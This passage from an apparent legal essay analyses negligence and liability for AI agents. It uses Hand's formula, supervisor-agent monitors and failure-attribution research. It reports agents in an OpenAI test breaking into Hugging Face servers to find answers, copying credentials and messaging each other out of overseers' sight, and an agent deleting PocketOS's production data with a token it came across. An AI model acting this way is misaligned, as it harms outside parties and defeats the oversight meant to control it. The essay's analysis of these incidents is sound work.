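Fifteen years later, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, Judge Hand (1947) offered a way to decide which precautions are necessary. A tug's crew had adjusted the ropes holding some barges to a pier, and six barges broke loose. One of them, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left 21 hours before it broke loose, so nobody was on board to notice the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

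Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault for the attendant's absence. He considered the probability of an accident (*P*), the size of the loss (*L*) and the burden of taking the precaution (*B*). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *PL*

The earlier rule for when a supervisor agent should block an action is based on the same comparison. If a precaution prevents only part of the expected loss, only that part belongs in the comparison.

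Suppose a company's agents have a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a $2 million loss, an expected loss of $100,000 a year. A supervisor agent costs $30,000 a year and prevents 83 per cent of the loss, the share of overeager actions that auto mode caught in Anthropic's test, which leaves an expected loss of $17,000 a year. A full-time human reviewer costs $60,000 and catches 5 per cent of what the supervisor agent misses, about the same share as Anthropic's paid testers caught. The table adds two invented alternatives, part-time review of only the most dangerous actions and a system of backups.

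| Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected loss it prevents | Negligent to omit under the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor agent alone | $30,000 | $83,000 (83% of $100,000) | Yes |
| Full-time reviewer, added to the supervisor agent | $60,000 | $850 (5% of $17,000) | No |
| Careful part-time review, added to the supervisor agent | $3,000 | $8,500 (50% of $17,000) | Yes |
| Backups alone | $2,000 | $90,000 (90% of $100,000) | Yes |
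| Supervisor agent, added to the backups | $30,000 | $8,300 (83% of $10,000) | No |

Whether reasonable care requires a supervisor agent depends on what other precautions the company has taken. A company with good backups might reasonably do without one, at least if the only harm its agents can do is delete data. Backups don't help if an agent sends the data to a stranger.

The answer also depends on how much of the loss the supervisor agent prevents, which nobody knows well. Without backups, this supervisor agent is worth its price if it prevents at least 30 per cent of the loss, and published catch rates fall on both sides of that figure. Even an agent that catches 83 per cent of harmful actions could prevent less than 83 per cent of the loss, if the actions it misses are the ones that cause the largest losses.

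The formula has other limits. It treats a 5 per cent chance of losing $2 million each year as equivalent to losing $100,000 every year, although the first is more likely to bankrupt a small client. It doesn't clearly account for harms that are hard to price, such as an employee's private medical details becoming public. And it determines only whether the company was careless, so clients may still bear losses that no worthwhile precaution would have prevented.

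Hand didn't apply the formula mechanically. He wrote that no general rule could determine when a barge needs an attendant, because the danger varies with the time and place, and he accepted that custom might settle whether someone had to be aboard at night. He decided only that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour, unless there was a good excuse.

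### Whether having a supervisor agent is enough

Using a supervisor agent is evidence that a company tried to be careful, but both of Hand's cases suggest that it would not be a complete defence. In *Carroll Towing*, he held that tying up a barge properly does not always excuse leaving it unattended, because ropes sometimes fail. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the tugs' owner was at fault, but so was the barges' owner, which had inspected the barges' pumps only superficially. Hand accepted that a sound barge may leak in a gale, which is why it needs working pumps.

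Every supervisor agent will miss some harmful actions, so a careful company needs a way to limit the damage, and needs to test that safeguard before relying on it.

Published miss rates strengthen this argument, since a company that has read them can't call a miss unforeseeable. The suppliers' advice also strengthens it. Anthropic says its classifier is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. If a company replaced a careful reviewer with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure, a claimant's lawyer would probably quote both statements.

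The company could reply that Anthropic also made auto mode the default and reported that it matched or beat manual approval on every measure. But Anthropic compared auto mode with people who approve nearly everything, and the law requires the care a reasonable person would take, which may be more than most people take. If most people approve dangerous commands without reading them, they may be careless, as most tug owners were in 1928.

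How much human review is reasonable also depends on how well the supervisor agent handles the work in question. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, auto mode stopped only 19 per cent of the forbidden actions. If the supervisor agent in the example prevented the same share of the loss, $81,000 a year would remain. A careful reviewer who prevented three quarters of that would save $60,750, slightly more than the $60,000 cost. A company that gives its agents vague instructions therefore can't justify dropping human review by citing results from clearly defined tasks.

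### What an alarm changes

Judge Learned Hand noted that a moored barge is more dangerous when a storm threatens. An alarm about an agent is similarly a sign that harm is more likely, and pausing the agent may prevent that harm at little cost. If an hour's pause costs $1,000 and the possible loss is $2 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the alarm has more than one chance in 2,000 of being right. A company that reasonably let an agent run in the morning might therefore be acting unreasonably if it let the agent continue after an alarm at noon.

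An alarm also gives the claimant a dated record of what the company's staff could have read. Without that record, the two sides may argue about what the company should have foreseen. Leaving the message unopened probably wouldn't help the company, because negligence covers what a reasonable person would have known as well as what the defendant actually knew. A vague alarm, or one among hundreds, is weaker evidence against the staff, though it may count against whoever set up the alarms.

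### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI faced this problem in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. The agents were taking an internal test of their ability to find and exploit security flaws, and went looking for the answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, copied login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also misused the systems of a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and an account on a service that OpenAI did not name. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

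Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. Intent would matter in a criminal case, but negligence doesn't require it.

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. The agents ran without the cyberattack protections, standing instructions and Auto-review that OpenAI uses in its products. Its system for reading agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding work, not on tests like this one. But other security monitoring was running, and staff had noticed problems well before the break-in.

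| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| May | One team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents in shared software, and agents using the internet without permission | The behaviour continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents taking the cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
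| 5 July | A second alert led responders to signs that someone had taken over the shared software | OpenAI took the software offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | A third alert led to evidence of the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

Axios concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of them. A court would try to avoid hindsight and consider what a careful responder should have done on 27 June. The alert that day did not mention Hugging Face, and the test was meant to measure how well the agents could break into systems. But a team had already seen agents get onto the internet without permission, so harm to outsiders was foreseeable.

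The response on 5 July was much more substantial, and the decision to resume testing two days later may be harder to defend. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not then know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. Other employees had known about it since May. American courts often treat what employees learn at work as known to their company, so OpenAI might still be held responsible even if the information had not reached those leaders.

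Most public information about May and June comes from OpenAI. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also analysed the incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events from 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the decision to let the test continue in June.

### OpenAI's claim about its own safeguards

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have detected the activity. After the incident, it ran preliminary experiments on records of the agents' actions, in which Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. OpenAI also believes that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

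The experiments are encouraging, but replaying a record can't show what persistent agents would have tried after being blocked. Detection might not have been enough either, since staff let the test continue after the June alert correctly identified suspicious activity.

The claim could also count against OpenAI. If it is right, the company already had an effective precaution and wasn't using it, which is harder to excuse than never having had one. OpenAI switched off the safeguards because they would have hidden what the models could do. That is a good reason not to block the agents' attempts within the test, but a weaker one for not having a monitor that alerts staff without interfering. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models.

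Its new procedures also change what happens after an alert. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone, at any hour, who can end the experiment. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. In June, staff let the test go on because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rules they would have to show that a serious alert was wrong before continuing.

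American courts generally don't accept improvements a company makes after an accident as proof that it was negligent before, partly because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. But if another company later ignores a similar alarm, the new procedures could still be evidence of what it could practicably have done.

### The investigations

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August as part of an investigation, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. The European Commission asked for information in October from both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests.

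The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

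The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such failures. A finding against either company might clarify what developers must do to control their agents during tests, but a fine would not compensate Hugging Face.

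### Whether the law rewards companies for not monitoring

If an ignored alarm is evidence of fault, a company might prefer to have no alarms. Suppose, using the earlier figures, that a company without a supervisor agent causes its clients $100,000 of losses a year on average, but keeps such poor records that they can prove fault for only 40 per cent of that amount. The company pays $40,000. With the $30,000 supervisor agent, losses fall to $17,000, but the alarms leave such good evidence that the company has to pay for all $17,000. It then spends $47,000 in total, so it saves $7,000 a year by not monitoring, even though monitoring would cut the combined cost to the company and its clients from $100,000 to $47,000.

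Part of the answer comes from *The T.J. Hooper*, in which the Second Circuit held tugs liable even though their captains never heard the weather forecasts, because proper equipment would have let them hear. A company can't rely on its ignorance as a defence if a careful company would have found out. In the example, monitoring becomes cheaper once clients can prove fault for more than 47 per cent of the losses.

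But proof was unusually easy in that case. The court had the text of the forecasts, and captains who had taken shelter testified about their decisions. A client harmed by an unmonitored agent would have to prove what a supervisor agent would have noticed, perhaps by running one on the agent's records, as OpenAI did with Auto-review. The client couldn't do this if the company kept no records. The threat of liability for failing to monitor therefore works best when companies must keep logs, or when courts presume fault if logs are missing. Strict liability would remove the problem in the example, because the company would pay the full $100,000 if it didn't monitor.

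A company doesn't become liable just by receiving an alarm from its supervisor agent. If it pauses the monitored agent, investigates and has good reason to resume, the record of those steps will help its defence. Directors have a separate reason not to avoid bad news, since they can breach their own duties by having no system for reporting serious risks.

Companies might buy a supervisor agent but set it to raise very few alarms, which would make them look responsible while producing little embarrassing evidence. A court could still examine the settings, but it would need an expert to explain which alarms a more sensible setting would have produced.

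### The payroll company's standard of care

The payroll company had a supervisor agent, but reasonable care may not have required one. Suppose the chance of losing a client's records was 1 per cent a year, making the expected loss $5,000. That is far too little to justify a $30,000 supervisor agent for this risk alone. A holding folder for deleted files that cost $500 a year and prevented nine losses in ten would reduce the expected loss by $4,500. Under Hand's formula, the company would be negligent for not having the folder, but not for lacking a supervisor agent.

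Having the supervisor agent would not excuse the company for lacking a holding folder, because supervisor agents have done worst in tests on vague clean-up instructions. If the company did have a holding folder, and it failed for a reason that nobody could have expected, the company would have a much better defence, because it could show that it had taken the cheap, reliable precaution and paid for a supervisor agent as well.

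The payroll alert came late, so ignoring it would add to the company's fault only if a quick response could still have saved something. That might be true if, for example, the storage system kept deleted files for an hour. Hand reasoned the same way in *Carroll Towing*. The attendant's absence did not cause the collision, so Hand made the barge's owner share only the cost of the sinking, which someone on board could have prevented.

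An earlier alert would be much more damaging to the payroll company. If the supervisor agent had reported a month earlier that the task agent was treating current clients' folders as old files, and nobody had restricted the task agent's access, the company would have had notice of exactly this danger and plenty of time to prevent it.

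## Whether a failure can be traced to one agent and one party

The client's claim for breach of contract may need little investigation, but nearly every other claim depends on showing what went wrong. To win a claim against the supplier, the client must prove that the supervisor agent's mistake helped to cause the loss. If the payroll company compensates its client and seeks some of the money from its suppliers, it must prove much the same. Before disciplining the named owner, the board needs to know whether opening the alert could have prevented any of the loss. Even a compensation fund that would pay the client regardless of fault would have to work out whom to pursue afterwards.

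### Four explanations and the records behind them

An investigator at the payroll company would find an empty folder and four plausible explanations, more than one of which could be true.

| Explanation | Records that would support it or rule it out | Who probably holds them |
|---|---|---|
| The task agent erred | The employee's exact words, each tool call and its result, the version of the model | Payroll company and developer |
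| The supervisor agent misread consent | What the supervisor agent received, its verdict and stated reason, the rules and model version in force that day | Supplier |
| The payroll company configured the system badly | A dated history of settings, exceptions and access rights, with the name of whoever changed them, and the state of the backups | Payroll company, and the supplier for some settings |
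| The owner ignored the alert | The alert's wording, when it arrived, whether anyone opened it, the other alerts that day, the owner's powers | Payroll company |

The log would contain the same verdict, that the supervisor agent allowed the deletion, whether the payroll company had written an exception for clean-up commands or the agent had misread the instruction under its supplier's own rules. Only the settings in force at that moment would distinguish the two cases.

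The investigator also needs to know what information the supervisor agent received. If it received a list of the folder's contents that showed recent changes, and still approved the deletion, it made a bad judgement. If the supplier removes such results before the check, as Anthropic does, the supplier's design may be at fault instead.

Investigators could also rerun the supervisor agent on the same input, then change one thing, such as the wording of the instruction, to see whether the verdict changes. Because the agent can judge the same case differently each time, they would need many reruns, perhaps a hundred, to get a useful estimate of how often it makes the mistake. They could do this only if the supplier had kept the version that made the mistake.

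### Searching for the decisive error

A person could read the payroll agents' record in a few minutes. Other systems produce records hundreds of steps long, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the mistake that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a mistake as decisive if correcting it, and continuing properly from there, would have turned the failure into a success. If a record contains several decisive mistakes, the search should find the earliest.

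The Who&When dataset, built to test the idea, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. In each failure, the agents answered a difficult question wrongly, often after searching the web or reading files. Three experts spent 84 hours in total marking the responsible agent and the decisive step. On a first reading, each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of the cases, which they settled by discussion.

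Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read each record all at once, go through it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or narrow it down by repeatedly judging which half contained the mistake. The model was best at naming the agent when it read the whole record at once, and got 53.5 per cent right. It was best at finding the exact step when it went one step at a time, but got only 14.2 per cent right. Random guessing would have been right about 21 per cent of the time for the agent and 12 per cent for the step, so the model was barely better than chance at finding the step.

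The methods were more useful for whole collections of failures. On the records from one well-developed system, all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A supplier deciding what to repair could use that result, and so could an insurer, but it would not help a client trace the loss of a single folder.

The rule that the earliest mistake counts is misleading for supervisor agents, although it suits engineers, who want to repair whatever broke first. A supervisor checks an action that a task agent has already proposed, so its mistake almost always comes second. In the payroll case, either a better proposal or a correct block would have saved the records, but under the rule only the task agent would be at fault. A court can find that both mistakes caused the loss, and it can also consider the employee who wrote the instruction, who is left out under the dataset's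 rule because it covers only mistakes by agents.

### Results in late 2026

Accuracy has improved a good deal since then. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts at the end of a record and works backwards. It follows handovers between agents and distinctive names and numbers that recur, then gives a language model the linked steps and a short summary of the rest. Better models account for part of the improvement. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 read each whole record without CoLFA, it named the right agent in 66 per cent of cases and the right step in 28 per cent. With CoLFA, those figures rose to 70 and 46 per cent.

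In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models directly which agent caused a failure. Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the agent in long records, but the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 records. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small program to rank the steps of a record by their wording.

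| Records | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all 184 failures | Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o, best method for each column | 54% | 14% |
| Who&When, all 184 failures | Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 46% |
| Who&When, some of the long records | Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 36% |
| LongRCA, 1,140 records averaging 156 steps | Luo and colleagues, two other models | 52% | 22–24% |
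| TraceElephant, 218 failures | Duan and colleagues | not tested | 27% |

Scores are much higher on artificial failures. Duan and colleagues' program found the exact step in 91 per cent of the records they used from a dataset called Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the dataset's makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept those that then failed. This makes the right answer certain, but real failures often contain several mistakes. The inserted errors may also be recognisable by their form, since the program still found 87 per cent of them after the researchers hid the content words. It found 49 per cent in a kind of agent system it had not trained on, no better than always choosing the last step.

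The models may be able to do more than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small Qwen model as it read the short records. The classifier picked the right step 48 per cent of the time, while the model's answers were right at most 14 per cent of the time.

For now, this software can suggest where an investigator should look first, but it can't prove which agent caused the failure. A method that identifies the right agent in seven cases out of ten may be wrong in the case before the court, and in a system with only two agents, like the payroll company's, a random guess would be right half the time.

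### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 was easy to trace to a command, which the founder, Jer Crane, was able to publish within about a day. It was much less clear who was responsible. The agent had been working in a test environment when it came across an access token, a kind of password for software, and used it to delete the storage volume in nine seconds. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane mainly blames Cursor, the agent's maker, and Railway, the storage company.

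According to Crane, PocketOS had created the token only to manage web addresses, and nothing warned the company that it could also delete data. Railway's system required no confirmation. It also kept the customer's backups in the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too, and the newest other copy was three months old. Crane points out that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands.

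*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, gives Railway's account. Crane had written that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that this option was not obvious when creating a token. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older route that deleted the volume immediately. Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere, though the deletion made them appear unavailable.

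| Company | What it controlled | Response |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The project's safety rules, where it kept the token, any independent backup | Crane says that the company would not have stored the token had it known the token's powers |
| Cursor | The agent's standing instructions and any block on destructive commands | No public statement in the first days |
| Anthropic | The model, Claude Opus 4.6 | No public statement in the first days |
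| Railway | What tokens could do, the delay before deletion, where backups were | Restored the data, added the 48-hour delay to every route, and began reviewing how it presents tokens |

Several of these decisions pass the test for a decisive mistake. PocketOS would have kept its data if the agent had stopped to ask, if the token had been narrower in scope, or if the older route had included the delay. The earliest decision was probably the creation of the token, months or days before the agent started work, so a search of the agent's record would not find it.

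Crane also asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and listed the rules it had broken. Calling this a "confession" overstates its value as evidence, because a language model's explanation is new text written in answer to a question, and it may be plausible without being accurate. The command, the token and the time of the request are better evidence because other systems recorded them.

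*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data about two days after the deletion, within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane. Apparently all of it was recovered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In the meantime, customers arrived at car rental firms on a Saturday morning, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

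PocketOS and those firms therefore bore the harm from the disruption, at least at first. Crane said he had contacted lawyers, but none of these accounts mentions a lawsuit or any compensation. The AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page lists him as the deployer, which describes his role but does not establish whether he was at fault.

### When one agent chooses another

PocketOS knew which companies were involved. That is harder to know if agents pass work to each other. Suppose the payroll agent handed its clean-up to a storage company's agent, which handed the deletions to a third company's agent, and along the way the instruction to delete "old files" became an instruction to delete "client folders". The payroll company might not know that the third agent existed.

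Gabison and Xian start with the company that started the work, which may be liable for negligent selection if it carelessly chose an unsuitable agent. Once that agent starts choosing others, Gabison and Xian think a claim for negligent supervision is more likely. The payroll company would then have to show that it took reasonable care to control the whole chain, including the agents it did not choose.

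They reject holding only the orchestrator's developer responsible for the whole chain, because the companies behind the other agents would then have no reason to improve them. The developer could respond by dropping unreliable agents or demanding compensation from their makers, but either response would also require tracing the failure to a particular agent.

Courts could divide the loss according to how much each company contributed, but Gabison and Xian expect them to avoid this where they can because the contributions are hard to estimate. If a court can't separate the causes, it may make each company liable for the whole loss (joint and several liability). If a system is too opaque for anyone to explain, a court may infer carelessness from the harm itself. Good records of what an agent did may therefore help a company show that it took reasonable care.

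### A log at every handover

Anita Srinivasan, writing in June 2026, wants lawmakers to require such records before serious losses force courts to improvise. At every handover between agents, a log would record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. Each agent would also have a verifiable identity, because a log is of little use if nobody can connect the agent named in it to a company. The law would then need explicit rules for dividing liability among companies whose agents had worked together without anyone choosing the combination.

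In the example with three companies, the log would show which agent first wrote "client folders". Some of the technical groundwork exists. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has published common formats for recording agents' actions and tool calls. Anthropic and Google have each released a protocol for how agents communicate across company boundaries. NIST, the US standards agency, made agent identity a research priority in 2026. Srinivasan argues that a legal duty to use these tools is still missing.

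Storing the logs should be cheap. If the payroll company's agents took 10,000 actions a week and each entry filled 50 kilobytes, a year's log would come to 26 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Reading the log costs more. The experts who annotated Who&When took about 27 minutes per failure, or $46 at $100 an hour. That is small compared with a $500,000 loss, though lawyers and witnesses would add far more. But it exceeds some losses, such as the $31 that OpenAI's Operator agent spent without permission. Automated searches may therefore be most useful for small losses, where a rough answer is better than none. These searches are also starting to need less computation. On long records, CoLFA used about 22,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per failure, compared with 950,000 for a model that checked the same records step by step.

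Privacy is a more serious objection. A full log of a payroll agent's work would contain salaries, bank details and perhaps reasons for sick leave, which would attract thieves. Gabison and Xian warn that delegation can already spread information that nobody authorised the agents to share. Sending the whole log to every company in the chain would make this worse. Each company could instead keep its own part under a shared reference number and hand it over only when a court or a legal disclosure duty required it. Companies could also record a file's name, date and digital fingerprint without its contents. Those records would show that the payroll agent deleted recently changed files, but they might not settle a dispute about what a document said.

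A complete log shows what happened, but it does not show who had a duty to prevent it. The payroll log might establish that the supervisor agent approved the deletion at 10:02 because it took "clean up old files" as permission. Whether the supplier owed the client a duty of care, or the payroll company had promised to keep a backup, depends on contracts and legal rules. Logs are also poor at recording omissions, such as a manager's failure to ask how often the supervisor agent misses problems. Similarly, identifying an agent's developer does not show whether the developer's design or the customer's settings led to the mistake. The payroll company already knew who had made both its agents, so verified identities would have added nothing to its case.

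### Dividing $500,000 when one company cannot pay

Suppose the investigation succeeds, and a court puts 50 per cent of the responsibility on the payroll company, 30 per cent on the supervisor supplier and 20 per cent on the developer. Their shares of the $500,000 are $250,000, $150,000 and $100,000. The supplier is insolvent and pays nothing.

If each company owes only its own share, the client receives $350,000 and bears the remaining $150,000 of the loss. Under joint and several liability, the client can collect the full $500,000 from either solvent company. How much each of those two finally pays depends on whom the client pursues and whether the law makes them share the supplier's part.

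| Rule | Client receives | Payroll company finally pays | Developer finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company owes only its share | $350,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 |
| Client collects everything from the payroll company, which recovers the developer's share | $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Client collects everything from the developer, which recovers the payroll company's share | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
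| The two solvent companies divide the missing $150,000 in proportion to their shares, 5 to 2 | $500,000 | $357,143 | $142,857 |

Joint and several liability can be hard on a company with a small share of the responsibility. In the third row, the developer pays half the loss although the court found it only 20 per cent responsible. Dividing the shortfall in proportion to responsibility reduces this burden. Without joint and several liability, the client would bear the shortfall, although it did nothing wrong and did not choose the supplier.

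The liability rule also determines who needs the tracing to be accurate. If each company owes only its share, the payroll company gains by blaming the bankrupt supplier. If it shifted ten percentage points of responsibility to the supplier, it would save $50,000 and the client would lose the same amount. The client would have to contest the shift using records that the companies hold. Under joint and several liability, the client would still receive $500,000, and the companies would argue over the percentages among themselves.

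All these figures assume that each company is legally liable to the client, which is doubtful for the supplier and the developer because the law limits recovery of purely financial loss. If only the payroll company is liable, for instance because it broke its contract, it owes the whole $500,000 and has to seek the other shares itself. It would then have to cover any share that an insolvent supplier couldn't pay, so it has a good reason to ask for proof of insurance before buying a supervisor agent.
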